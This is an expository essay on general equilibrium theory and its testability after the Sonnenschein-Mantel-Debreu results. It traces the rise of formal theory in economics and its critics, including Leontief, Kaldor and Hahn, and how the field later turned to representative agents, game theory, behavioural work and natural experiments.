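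Kirman drew the most radical conclusion in a 1989 article subtitled "The Emperor Has No Clothes". He argued that the standard assumptions about individuals do not guarantee a unique or stable equilibrium, and that they leave general equilibrium theory without claims that evidence could refute. He thought economists might have to theorize about groups whose collective behaviour is coherent, instead of starting from isolated individuals. Ackerman (1999), in *Still Dead After All These Years*, reports that analysts traced the instability both to aggregation and to the unpredictability of individual preferences. If preferences are part of the cause, evidence about people's actual preferences could change what economists conclude about stability.

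### Is the theory empirically empty?

Kenneth Arrow wrote that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications". Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002), in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*, quote this and call it overly pessimistic. They object that the SMD results concern excess demand as a function of prices, which nobody can observe, because a market in equilibrium reveals excess demand at only one set of prices, where it is zero. But economists can observe how equilibrium prices change when people's endowments or incomes change, and the theory does restrict those changes.

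Brown and Matzkin had already derived such restrictions in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* (1996). Testing them requires data on market prices, each person's income and the total endowment of each good, but not on what each person bought. Brown and Matzkin write down inequalities that must hold if everyone is maximizing some utility function, then eliminate the unobservable terms algebraically, which leaves conditions on the data alone.

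Data of this kind can refute the theory. For example, two people, A and B, might trade apples and loaves in two different years.

| | Apples | Loaves | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | A's income | B's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

In year 1, A has 12 to spend but there are only two loaves, so A must spend at least 10 on apples and ends up with at least five. In year 2 there are only two apples, so A ends up with at least five loaves. A's year-2 bundle would have cost at most 9 in year 1, and A's year-1 bundle would have cost at most 4.50 in year 2, when A had 6. So in each year A turned down the other year's bundle although it was cheaper. If A always wants more of something, no unchanging preferences can explain this, so these prices and incomes cannot come from a general equilibrium with rational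 consumers.

But if nobody had recorded the incomes, the refutation would fail. Perhaps A wants only apples and had an income of 20 in year 1 and 1 in year 2, while B wants only loaves and had 2 and then 10. A then buys all the apples each year, B buys all the loaves, and every market clears. Apples are expensive in year 1, when they are plentiful, and cheap in year 2, when they are scarce, but only because A had most of the income in year 1 and B had most of it in year 2.

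Chiappori and colleagues prove that both halves of this hold much more generally. If an observer knows how equilibrium prices respond to each person's endowment, the theory restricts that response. In one two-good example, the price is a ratio of weighted sums of everyone's endowments, and the theory forces many of the weights to be the same for different people. The observer can also work out each person's preferences from the prices, except for some special kinds of preferences, including homothetic ones. But if the observer knows only the total endowments, and there are at least as many people as goods, any sufficiently smooth local relationship between those totals and prices fits the theory under some unobserved redistribution.

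So the theory is "empirically empty" only for purely aggregate data, and data that include individual incomes or endowments can test it. These tests are of limited help, because economists who want to explain the prices of a whole economy rarely know every participant's income, and because the tests assume that preferences stay fixed between observations. Some parts of the theory can't be tested even with individual data. Brown (1996), in *Three Lectures on The Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, distinguishes the testable hypothesis that demand comes from utility maximization from the untestable hypotheses that the observed equilibrium is locally unique and that it is locally stable. Observations of equilibrium prices can therefore neither refute nor support the assumption that the economy is stable.

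### Restrictions on the distribution of income

Another way to restore content is to add a fact about the population. Werner Hildenbrand did this in 1983 with the distribution of income. Suppose everyone has the same preferences and an income y that does not depend on prices, and let x(y) be the amount of some good that a person with income y buys. A small price rise costs this person purchasing power in proportion to x(y), so the income effect reduces their purchases in proportion to x(y)x′(y). This can be negative, since people buy less of some goods as they get richer. But if ρ(y) is the density of people at each income, integrating by parts gives an average over the whole population of

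∫ x(y)x′(y)ρ(y) dy = −½ ∫ x(y)²ρ′(y) dy,

provided that people with no income buy nothing and the density fades out at the top. If there are always fewer people at higher incomes, ρ′ is negative and the average is positive. Income effects then reinforce substitution effects, and market demand for the good falls when its price rises. Kirman and Koch could get arbitrary excess demand from people with identical preferences because they were free to choose the distribution of income, and Hildenbrand's condition takes away that freedom.

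Real income distributions rise to a peak before they fall, so the condition is false. In *Market Demand* (1994), Hildenbrand replaced it with the hypothesis that households' spending patterns become more spread out as income rises, and found support for this in British and French household surveys. His argument still treats incomes as independent of prices. In general equilibrium theory, people earn income by selling their endowments, so price changes redistribute income, and this redistribution is the source of the SMD results. His argument is therefore better evidence about short-run demand for consumer goods than about the equilibrium of an entire economy.

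### Laboratory economies

Experimenters have tested markets with the awkward properties that the SMD results allow. They give people fictional goods and pay them according to the combination they end up with, so the payment schedule acts as an artificial preference. *Naturally Occurring Preferences and General Equilibrium* (Crockett, Friedman and Oprea 2020) reviews this work. Charles Plott (2000), for instance, built two-good markets in which sellers offered more as the price fell, as A does in the textbook example, which created several equilibria. Walras's rule of price adjustment predicted which one the market reached. In another experiment, some equilibria gave nearly all the gains to one side, and the same rule, together with the starting conditions, strongly predicted prices and final allocations. These markets were therefore predictable despite having several equilibria, but only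 with a theory of how prices move.

The experimenters chose the preferences in such markets, so the results cannot show whether real preferences cause the same trouble. Crockett and colleagues instead studied 112 people's own preferences. The goods were two kinds of token, one that paid out if a coin landed heads and one that paid out if it landed tails. Half the participants started with 100 heads tokens and the rest with 76 tails tokens. Each participant chose how many to trade at 25 different prices, then chose again at the same prices. Adding up any group's choices gave its excess demand without assuming a form for its members' utility functions.

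The researchers first combined the choices of two people, one of each type, as if the economy consisted of many copies of them. About 40 per cent of these economies were pathological, usually because they had several equilibria and sometimes because they had none in the range of prices tested. The rate was almost 60 per cent when both people strongly preferred a balanced mix of tokens, and 15 per cent when neither did. But in economies of twelve people drawn at random, the overall rate fell from 40 to 15 per cent, and the economy of all 112 people had a single, stable equilibrium.

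The researchers also ran 16 real markets, none of them pathological, with twelve active traders each. A computer announced prices and adjusted them by Walras's rule, and nobody traded until the process ended. Final prices had a correlation of 0.85 with the predictions and fell inside the predicted interval in 10 of the 16 markets. The researchers had classified ten markets in advance as robust to the inconsistencies in people's choices, and nine of those ended inside the interval, compared with one of the other six.

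This is the best direct evidence that diversity among people can remove the pathologies, though it comes from economies with only two goods, where prices cannot circle as they do in Scarf's example. Aggregate excess demand in the larger economies was orderly because participants differed from one another, not because each was rational. Nearly 30 per cent of them often bought a fixed minimum of the more expensive token and spent the rest of their money on the cheaper one, a rule of thumb the researchers judged inconsistent with standard economic preferences. The experimenters had to measure the differences among participants, since no axiom of individual choice implies them.

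## How formal theory became the standard in economics, and who objected

Formal theory had become the most prestigious kind of work in economics within about a generation, before Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved their theorems in the early 1970s. In *The Formalist Revolution of the 1950s*, Blaug (2003) ranks the change with the Keynesian revolution of the 1930s and credits the economist Benjamin Ward with recognising it first, in 1972. Most of the prominent objectors were insiders, and several had built mathematical theories of their own.

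### Cowles, Bourbaki and Debreu

Much of the new style came from the Cowles Commission, a research institute that the investor Alfred Cowles founded in 1932 and that moved to the University of Chicago in 1939. Düppe and Weintraub (2013), in *Siting the New Economic Science*, credit it with the technical standards behind most advances in economics in the decades after the Second World War. Its motto was "Science is Measurement", but Orozco Espinel, in *Rigorism and Abstraction*, finds a tension between theoretical and empirical research across its successive projects. Tjalling Koopmans, who became director of research in 1948, shifted the balance towards theory, and the motto became "Theory and Measurement".

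Debreu joined Cowles in 1950. He had trained as a mathematician in wartime Paris under Henri Cartan, a founder of the group that published as Nicolas Bourbaki. The group aimed to rebuild all of mathematics on set theory, and its members studied abstract structures without regard to what they might describe. Weintraub and Mirowski (1994), in *The Pure and the Applied*, admit that applying Bourbaki's approach to an empirical subject sounds like an oxymoron, and use Debreu's career to explain how it happened in economics.

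Debreu separated form from interpretation most completely in his book *Theory of Value* (1959). His 1954 article with Arrow had an introduction and a historical note, both written by Arrow. Düppe (2010) points out in *Gerard Debreu’s Secrecy* that the book's proof drops the article's fictitious price-setter and never uses the word "competition". Debreu held that an existence proof evaluates a model and establishes nothing about the real world. He also expected little from research on how an economy reaches equilibrium. Outside equilibrium the same good may sell at several prices, so a theorist who gives each good a single price has already assumed part of what the research is meant to explain.

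All seven reviewers of the book had reservations about its purity and regretted that it left out monopoly, money and effects on third parties such as pollution. Leonid Hurwicz, a sympathetic reader who had worked at Cowles, wanted examples of economies that have no equilibrium because one of the assumptions fails.

Düppe suggests that pure theory was politically useful. Cowles needed money from the Air Force and RAND, a military research institute, during the McCarthy years, and pure theory supported its claim to be non-partisan. That might explain why Cowles welcomed Debreu, but not why the rest of the profession followed. Faria, Goel and Manage (2023), in *The path of economics research production*, list more ordinary causes, including the advantages of mathematics as a method, new mathematical journals, and the arrival of mathematicians such as von Neumann. They also conjecture that theorists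 wrote more because empirical research lagged behind and was unlikely to test their work.

### Leontief's alternative

Wassily Leontief of Harvard also had a mathematical theory of a whole economy, but he started from measurements. He wanted to fill what he called the "empty boxes" of general equilibrium theory with statistics, and in the 1930s he collected figures from engineers and engineering publications on what each industry used to make its products.

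Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, that mining a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel, and that consumers want 95 tonnes of steel and no coal. If s and c are the total outputs of steel and coal, then

s = 0.1c + 95 and c = 0.5s,

so the economy must produce 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. With many industries the equations become x = Ax + d, where x lists the outputs, d lists the final demands and A is a table of measured coefficients such as 0.5 and 0.1. The solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. This "input-output analysis" lets a planner trace how a change in demand for one product affects every industry, including those that supply its suppliers.

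At a meeting in December 1948, most of the discussants criticized Leontief for keeping the coefficients fixed, since a steelmaker might use less coal if coal became expensive. Koopmans objected instead that this was not general equilibrium analysis, because nobody in the model makes a choice. He and others were developing models in which each industry chooses among several processes, with Leontief's as the special case where there is only one. Carret (2022), in *Understanding the bitterness of Wassily Leontief*, argues that this made input-output analysis a subordinate theory and removed its main purpose, which was to collect data. The generalization was mathematically correct. But separating form from interpretation can lose what mattered most to Leontief, the actual values of the coefficients, because the formal theory treats them only as symbols.

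In *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957), Koopmans suggested that some economists should build consistent models while others test them, as theoretical and experimental physicists do, so long as information flows freely between the two groups. Leontief (1958), in *The State of Economic Science*, replied that only classical physics, a nearly finished subject, works like that. He imagined a team of logicians cleaning up thirty years of economic theory, and predicted that the corrected version would explain the facts about as well as the old one. He thought the harder task, and the core of an empirical science, was deciding how to define, classify and measure things so that a model's terms refer to something. He doubted that a specialist in deduction and a specialist in facts could do this by negotiation. He wanted every graduate student to learn basic mathematics and also do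 substantial empirical work.

### Journals, departments and graduate training

In his 1990 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Debreu measured how far the change had gone.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pages a year in the leading journals of mathematical economics | under 400 (1943–44) | over 5,000 (1977) |
| Refereed pages with mathematics in the *American Economic Review* | under 3% (1940) | nearly 40% (1990) |
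| Professors in 13 leading American departments who were Fellows of the Econometric Society | under 1% (1940) | nearly 50% (1990) |

The *American Economic Review* figures are the strongest evidence because they measure shares of pages in a general journal, whereas the page counts partly reflect the growth of economics as a whole. The society, which promotes mathematical and statistical economics, also grew from 46 to 422 Fellows over the same fifty years. Fellows nevertheless received 25 of the first 30 Nobel awards in economics. All 13 departments required or strongly recommended that applicants know calculus and linear algebra.

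Debreu's figures combine mathematics that uses data with mathematics that does not, but Leontief had counted the two separately in a 1982 letter to *Science*. About half of the articles in the *American Economic Review* from 1972 to 1976 presented mathematical models without any data, and the share rose to 54 per cent in the next five years. Only about 1 per cent analysed data that the authors had gathered themselves. In the letter, Leontief complains of formulas that lead from "entirely arbitrary assumptions to precisely stated but irrelevant theoretical conclusions". *Academic Economics*, a blog post by Economic Sociology & Political Economy, reproduces much of the letter.

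Koopmans's division of labour would produce many articles without data, so the lack of data is not a fault in itself. The count supports Leontief only if nobody else was testing the models properly. He thought nobody was, because econometricians kept fitting new formulas to essentially the same data without learning much more about how an economy works.

Graduate students learned that the profession valued mathematics more than knowledge of the economy. Arjo Klamer and David Colander surveyed students at six leading American departments and published the results in 1987. Asked what would make a student succeed, 57 per cent said excellence in mathematics was very important. Only 3 per cent said the same of a thorough knowledge of the economy, and 68 per cent called it unimportant.

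In 1988 the president of the American Economic Association responded to complaints of this kind by appointing a commission on graduate education, chaired by Anne Krueger, with Arrow among its twelve members. It surveyed the 91 departments that trained 90 per cent of the country's new PhD economists, according to The American Prospect. The report came out in 1991 and later in Spanish, as Krueger, Arrow and colleagues (2004), *Informe de la Comisión de Estudios de Posgrado en Economía*. The commission's central concern was that graduate education had moved away from real economic problems. Employers outside universities were deeply dissatisfied with the new PhDs they hired, and some students from other fields could graduate with little or no knowledge of economic institutions. The commission warned of "idiot savants skilled in technique but innocent of real economic issues", in a sentence that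 became the title of Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *economics graduate programs may be turning out a generation with too many* (2014).

Critics of formalism have often quoted the report, but it only partly supports them. The commission stated that the weakness was not excessive mathematics. It wanted departments to teach students how to apply their tools, and thought this would require little or no cut in technical training. It noted that some economists worried about "empty formalism", while others were excited by what the new methods made possible. Twenty years later, Colander's *Adding A Bit More Creativity to the Graduate Economics Core* still compared the first year of graduate school to a boot camp in technique.

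### Whether assumptions need to be realistic

Leontief gave his best-known criticism of formal theory in December 1970, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association. He said that authors spend most of an article deriving a model's formal properties, although any competent referee can take the algebra as correct. By the time they interpret the conclusions, everyone has forgotten the assumptions, and the model's usefulness depends on whether those assumptions are true. He made the same complaint in his Nobel lecture three years later, observing that when something is impossible to measure, a "speculative" theorist can make a convenient but unrealistic assumption, while someone who intends to use data cannot.

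Milton Friedman had already argued the opposite in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He thought economists should judge a theory by the "precision, scope, and conformity with experience" of its predictions, a phrase the Mises Institute quotes. In his view, an important theory explains a great deal with very little, so its assumptions will always be false as descriptions. In his example, a botanist predicts where a tree's leaves will be dense by supposing that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given where the others are. Leaves don't do this, but the prediction may still be good.

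Friedman's example also shows the limits of his argument. If someone turned a potted tree around, leaves that sought sunlight would move to the bright side at once, but real leaves would stay where they are until new ones grew. Anyone who applies the theory in new circumstances therefore needs to know which of its assumptions are false. Economists often face new circumstances, because governments ask them about policies that nobody has tried.

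Economists also have trouble testing predictions well enough to choose between theories. Robert Solow, another Nobel laureate, explains in *Economic History and Economics* that many competing hypotheses roughly fit the available data. Telling them apart would take long series of observations made under unchanging conditions, which economies rarely provide. If economists cannot choose between theories by their predictions, direct evidence about the assumptions becomes more valuable, as Leontief held.

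Friedman's argument defends only theories that make predictions. The general equilibrium model predicts little about aggregate data, as the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu (SMD) results soon showed, and Debreu did not defend it on the basis of its predictions. Friedman belonged to the Chicago economics department, which was often at odds with the Cowles Commission.

### What the invisible hand requires

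In his 1970 address, Leontief also quoted Frank Hahn, a recent president of the Econometric Society, who found "something scandalous" in so many people refining the analysis of economic states without giving any reason to expect that those states would ever occur. Hahn was a leading general equilibrium theorist and was then writing a major treatise on the subject with Arrow.

Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, went much further in *The Irrelevance of Equilibrium Economics* (1972). He compared the theory's unrealistic assumptions to scaffolding. Theorists had promised to take it down once the building could stand, he argued, but they added more with each attempt to make the theory rigorous. This charge is serious under the standard for idealizations set out earlier, because it implies that the results do not survive more realistic assumptions. It is partly unfair, since McKenzie and others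 did weaken several of the original conditions.

Kaldor's more specific objection, which they did not remove, concerned increasing returns. When a market grows, firms can specialize and use larger machines, which lowers costs and enlarges the market further. A region that starts slightly ahead may therefore stay ahead. Kaldor concluded that economists could not explain such an economy by taking its resources and tastes as given and solving for an equilibrium, because its resources at any time are largely the result of its earlier growth.

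Hahn answered critics of this kind in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *On the Notion of Equilibrium in Economics* (1973). He valued the theory mainly as a way to refute claims. For example, someone might claim that nobody needs to worry about running out of a resource such as oil, because market prices will ensure its proper use. The welfare theorems support this only if people can already trade oil for delivery at every future date and in every contingency, and most of those markets do not exist. Hahn thought this use was almost enough to justify the theory, because many people who praise the invisible hand do not understand what they are assuming.

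Hahn's example is a good defence of having the theorem. Before Arrow and Debreu, nobody could list conditions under which the invisible hand certainly works, and people arguing about policy can now go through that list item by item. But the conditions are only sufficient, and markets might work tolerably well when some of them fail, so the theory can show that an argument for markets is incomplete without showing that markets fail. Hahn's example also doesn't require the decades of further refinement that he had called scandalous.

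Blaug complained that the formalists had changed the question. Walras had wanted to know how actual markets reach equilibrium, but after 1954 theorists concentrated on whether a system of equations has a solution. Competition, which had meant a process in which rival firms cut prices and look for better products, came to mean an end state in which every firm takes prices as given. This account fits Debreu, who was not interested in what happens outside equilibrium, but it is less fair to Arrow and Hurwicz, who worked on stability in the late 1950s.

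Debreu defended rigour by pointing first to the weakness of economic evidence. Physicists can sometimes break the rules of mathematical deduction because experiments will show whether they have gone wrong. Economists have no such secure experimental base, he argued, so they have to be strict about logic. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory is useless. Rigour also lets later researchers build on a result without checking it again.

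All this is true, but Leontief started from the same shortage of facts and concluded that economists should collect more. Logic cannot do for economics what experiments do for physics, because consistency rules out so little. Debreu's own 1974 theorem is the best illustration, because it means that economists can learn how excess demand behaves in an actual economy only by observing it.

### Ideas that nobody could model

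Paul Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel award for work on trade and economic geography, described a less visible harm in essays of the 1990s. In the 1940s and 1950s, development economists such as Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Albert Hirschman argued that a poor country might stay poor because no single factory would be profitable alone, even though many factories built together would be. They made this argument mostly in words. As the profession came to expect formal models, it lost interest in the idea, and returned to it only after Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a formal version in 1989.

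A numerical example based loosely on their model shows how this can happen. Suppose each industry has 100 craft workers, who each make one unit a day and sell it for 1. A factory needs 20 workers just to run, and each additional worker makes two units a day. It has to pay 1.50 a day to attract workers from the crafts, and competition from craft workers keeps its price at 1.

If only one industry builds a factory, it can sell about 100 units, because nearly all its customers are still poor. It needs 20 + 50 = 70 workers, who cost 105, so it loses 5. If every industry builds one, each factory employs 100 people, pays them 150 and makes 2 × 80 = 160 units. Wages and profits add up to 160, so people can afford to buy everything, and each factory makes a profit of 10.

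The existence theorem does not cover such an economy, because the factory has increasing returns. Economists had no convenient way to model a whole economy in which firms influence prices until the Dixit-Stiglitz model of 1977, in which many firms each sell a slightly different product.

Krugman compared the episode to the history of European maps of Africa. Early maps showed much of the interior, some of it accurately, based on travellers' reports. When mapmakers raised their standards of evidence, they left the interior blank, and for a time their maps contained less information about it. Krugman still sided with the modellers. He blamed the loss partly on Hirschman and others who rejected formal methods, and he thought economists had no real alternative to simplified models.

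Economists also had the option of allowing for economies of scale informally, or with models made for a particular policy question. John Hicks had advised this, according to Club Troppo's *Paul Krugman* (2018), a blog post on trade theory. The post argues that the new trade models were full of ad hoc assumptions anyway, and adds that Hicks's style of close reasoning in prose had become rare by then. The factory example partly supports this objection. Economists could easily have done its arithmetic in 1943, so mathematical difficulty alone can't explain a delay of more than forty years. They also had to accept a model with arbitrary special features, such as craft workers who hold the price at exactly 1.

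Krugman's case is stronger evidence than the journal counts are that formal theory crowded out other work, because it identifies an idea that economists had, neglected and later returned to. The 1989 model shows that the argument is coherent, but it would take empirical evidence to show that actual countries are poor for this reason.

### Why high office gave the critics so little influence

These critics were hard to dismiss as outsiders. Leontief was president of the Econometric Society in 1954 and of the American Economic Association in 1970, and he won the Nobel award in 1973. Robert Gordon used his own presidential address to the association in 1975 to complain that economists were giving up relevance for rigour. Kaldor became president of Britain's Royal Economic Society in 1974. In his address, Debreu said that Leontief's observations were still factual and Gordon's comments still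 relevant, and noted that neither man had altered the course of events.

Leontief's explanation in 1970 was that universities rewarded young economists for building complicated models, so those who were good at it got the jobs and later chose their successors. In his 1982 letter he added that the tenured members of leading departments controlled the training, promotion and research of their juniors, using methods that could resemble those of the Marines.

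Debreu describes much the same mechanism more politely. Economists with mathematical training judge papers and candidates by mathematical values, and authors know this and write accordingly. Pressure to publish also favours mathematical work, because people can become proficient at it when they are young. Economists who can't follow the work leave its evaluation to those who can, and so accept their values along with their expertise. Debreu, who had done as much as anyone to bring about the rise of mathematical economics, thought that its intellectual successes explained that rise only in part.

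Referees and hiring committees, rather than the presidents of learned societies, decide what the next generation works on. Leontief's success outside academic economics may also have weakened the pressure on his colleagues to change. Carret finds that governments, industries and international organizations took up input-output analysis as academic economists rejected it. This gave Leontief funding and recognition for decades, so he could continue his work without persuading the profession, which could carry on without him. Some fifteen years after his letter to *Science*, Times Higher Education's *Money modellers miss the point* described the modelling project as continuing largely unabated. Faria and colleagues attribute economists' later turn towards empirical work mainly to the rapid development of statistical methods, which cheap computing and new data had made possible.

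## What economists did after general equilibrium theory stalled

After the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu (SMD) results of the early 1970s, economists who still wanted to explain markets had to give something up. Some ignored the differences between consumers, some stopped trying to cover the whole economy at once, and some dropped the assumption of rational choice.

### One consumer in place of many

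Macroeconomists, who study national output, inflation and unemployment, still modeled the whole economy and assumed that individuals maximize, but they dropped the differences between people. In their models, a single "representative agent" makes all consumers' choices. One textbook consumer's excess demand does lead to a unique, stable equilibrium, so this assumption avoids the aggregation problem without solving it.

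Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that macroeconomists knew the SMD results and saw no way other than assuming a representative individual to get a unique, stable equilibrium from maximizing individuals. Some of them certainly knew, since Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent cite Sonnenschein in a 1978 paper quoted in the Uneasy Money blog post *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics*. They conjectured from his work that it is "without content" to claim that a set of economic statistics describes a competitive equilibrium. The post asks why, in that case, every model should have to assume equilibrium.

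Lucas also had a reason, unrelated to SMD, for starting from individuals. In 1976 he argued that statistical relationships, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, may change when governments try to exploit them, because people adjust their expectations. The SMD results may have discouraged macroeconomists from adding more households to their models, but they don't explain why macroeconomists wanted to model households at all.

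Kirman's most practical objection is that a representative consumer who matches the economy before a policy change can fail to match it afterward. Suppose A spends everything on x, B spends everything on y, and each has an income of 10. A single consumer with an income of 20 who always spends half on each good would buy the same amounts as A and B together. If the government takes 5 from A and gives it to B, the single consumer still has 20 and buys the same amounts as before, but actual spending on x falls from 10 to 5.

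The representative agent is also a poor guide to welfare. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which a single consumer always buys what two people buy in total, but prefers the first of two situations when both people prefer the second. Each person's welfare depends on what they consume themselves, which total purchases do not show.

Such a model is also hard to test, because a failed prediction may only mean that the economy does not behave like one person. In the United States, changes in labour income tend to last, so a consumer who plans ahead should raise spending by about as much as income rises. Total consumption moves less than this, which economists treated as a paradox. Kirman reports that Richard Clarida resolved it by letting people differ in age. For example, suppose a worker with 20 years of work and 20 years of retirement ahead gets a raise of $10 a year that lasts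 until retirement. Ignoring interest, the worker can spend only $5 a year more if the extra spending is to continue for life.

An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built an artificial economy of varied households. They found that a single household could match the combined behavior of them all only if its tastes kept changing or broke the usual rule that each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

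Economists could have kept the variety among people and relaxed the assumption of rationality instead. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in which sufficiently spread-out preferences produce a unique, stable equilibrium even if people do no more than stay within their budgets. Kirman later wrote that audiences were hostile when Hildenbrand proposed ignoring individual optimization and studying how behaviour is distributed across a population. So macroeconomists kept individual rationality and gave up the diversity that might have made equilibrium unique and stable.

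### Game theory and private information

Microeconomists also kept assuming that individuals maximize, but many stopped trying to model the whole economy. Game theory, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do, let them study bargaining, industries with only a few firms, and situations where some people know things that others don't, all of which the price-taking model leaves out.

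George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars became the standard example of private information. Suppose half the cars are good, worth 10 to their owners and 12 to buyers, and half are bad, worth 2 to their owners and 4 to buyers. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most 8, the average value to a buyer. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars reach the market, and buyers who realize this will pay no more than 4. No good car is sold, although a sale at any price between 10 and 12 would benefit both sides.

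This approach explained particular markets, and later helped economists design some, but it didn't restore a unique equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and theorists never agreed on a general rule for choosing among them. Kirman considered game theory an attractive alternative but noted that its macroeconomic applications usually had a few representative players, or many identical ones. He also thought standard game theory required players to know and calculate too much, and he preferred newer models in which people meet at random and copy whatever has worked for others.

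### Testing the axioms of choice

Behavioural economists directly questioned the assumption that individuals maximize. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published an experiment in which 95 people chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent of them chose the certain sum. When the same people chose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent preferred the larger prize.

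These majorities violate the independence axiom. The second pair of gambles is the first pair mixed with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing, since a quarter of 80 per cent is 20 per cent. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second implies the opposite.

In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, people still maximize a weighted sum. But the weights are no longer the probabilities themselves, and people value gains and losses from a reference point instead of their final wealth. The theory describes individuals better, but does not by itself produce a theory of markets, because economists still have to find out how people differ.

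### Natural experiments

Applied economists gave up the most theory. Some used natural experiments, in which an event the researcher did not arrange affects one group but not a similar one. In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its own the same. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants across the two states before and after the increase.

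| | Average staff before | Average staff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.2 |

Staff are in full-time equivalents, and rounding affects the last column. If staffing in New Jersey would otherwise have changed by the same amount as in Pennsylvania, the higher wage added about 2.8 jobs per restaurant, but the standard competitive model predicts a loss. Critics disputed the data and the comparison, but they could argue about that specific assumption.

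Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke named this movement the "credibility revolution" in 2010. They were responding to Edward Leamer, who had complained in 1983 that economists did not take each other's statistical work seriously, because the results depended on which variables the analyst chose to include. Angrist and Pischke credited the improvement since then mainly to better research design.

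The method compares two groups, so it cannot detect an effect that reaches both, such as a change in national prices or wages. General equilibrium theorists would recognise this limitation. In 1998 James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Christopher Taber simulated a $500 increase in college tuition subsidies. Enrolment rose by about 5 per cent with wages held fixed, but by only about half of one per cent when the extra graduates were allowed to lower graduates' wages. A natural experiment in one small district would have found roughly the larger figure, which would mislead a government planning a national subsidy.

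### What the leading journals published

Hamermesh (2012), in *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, classified 748 articles from three leading general journals by method, taking one year from each decade. The figures are percentages of articles.

| Year | Pure theory | Theory with simulation | Existing data | Authors' own data | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 50.7 | 1.5 | 39.1 | 8.7 | 0 |
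| 1973 | 54.6 | 4.2 | 37.0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 1983 | 57.6 | 4.0 | 35.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 1993 | 32.4 | 7.3 | 47.8 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 17.8 | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 19.1 | 8.8 | 29.9 | 34.0 | 8.2 |

*The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (Hamermesh, 2025) added 248 articles from 2024. The decline of pure theory had stopped, and articles using experiments or data their authors had collected made up over half of the total. Wider samples also show the empirical turn. Feng, Wang and Zhou (2026) found that 3,125 of the 5,589 papers (56 per cent) published in 27 top journals from 2014 to 2018 were empirical. *Network analysis of "top-five" economics journals* (Galofré-Vilà, 2026) found that theory's share of the five most prestigious journals fell between 2000 and 2024.

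The timing makes it hard to credit the critics or the SMD theorems with a move away from theory. Leontief gave his address in 1970 and the theorems were complete by 1974, yet pure theory had a larger share of articles in 1983 than in 1963. With about 125 articles a year, the increase could be chance, but economists clearly did not leave theory in large numbers in the decade after SMD. The theorems may still have ended much of the work on general equilibrium, because these counts would not show theorists moving from it to game theory.

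Easier access to computing and data fits the dates better. Theory's share fell by 25 percentage points between 1983 and 1993, and half of that share went to work on existing data sets. Personal computers were spreading in those years, but few economists could yet collect data online. After 1993, nearly all the growth was in work using data that authors assembled themselves, which the internet made much easier. Hamermesh speculates that computers and the internet contributed to these shifts, along with new economics laboratories, and that editors may have cut back on theory because few readers could follow it.

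Technology does not explain why economists changed how they used data. Card and Krueger's main comparison, for example, needed only a telephone survey and subtraction. Garg and Fetzer examined 44,852 papers for *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) and found that the share of claims backed by methods designed to identify causes rose from 7.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.7 per cent in 2020. The criticism that probably did matter here was Leamer's, which was aimed at empirical work and took hold once economists had a better method to switch to.

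There is also little sign that theory fell into disrepute. Biddle and Hamermesh found that universities and other employers still paid theorists more, even after applied microeconomists had partly abandoned theory. The premium may reflect scarce skills rather than esteem, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that critics discredited formal work. Separating the causes properly would require comparing fields or countries that got cheap data at different times.

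### Romer's charge of "mathiness"

Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel award for his work on economic growth, accused several prominent colleagues of misusing mathematics in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He defined "mathiness" as a style that mixes words and symbols, as real theory does, but leaves the links between them loose. One of his targets was a model with an input called "location", which had no unit of measurement and referred to nothing observable.

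His most exact example comes from a 2014 paper by Lucas and Benjamin Moll. Their model sustains growth by assuming that, from the start, there is no upper limit to what the most knowledgeable people know. Since this is hard to defend, they offered a version in which initial knowledge is limited but new knowledge arrives extremely rarely, and called the two "observationally equivalent". Romer objected that the equivalence depends on the order in which one takes two limits. Growth eventually reaches the same rate however rare the arrivals, but at any given date it gets closer to zero as arrivals become rarer. If new knowledge arrives about once in a million years, measured growth over the next thousand years will almost certainly be close to zero.

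Romer feared that economic theory would fail the way the used-car market does in Akerlof's model, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. If readers need hours of work to tell careful mathematics from mathiness, they will discount both, and authors will stop taking care.

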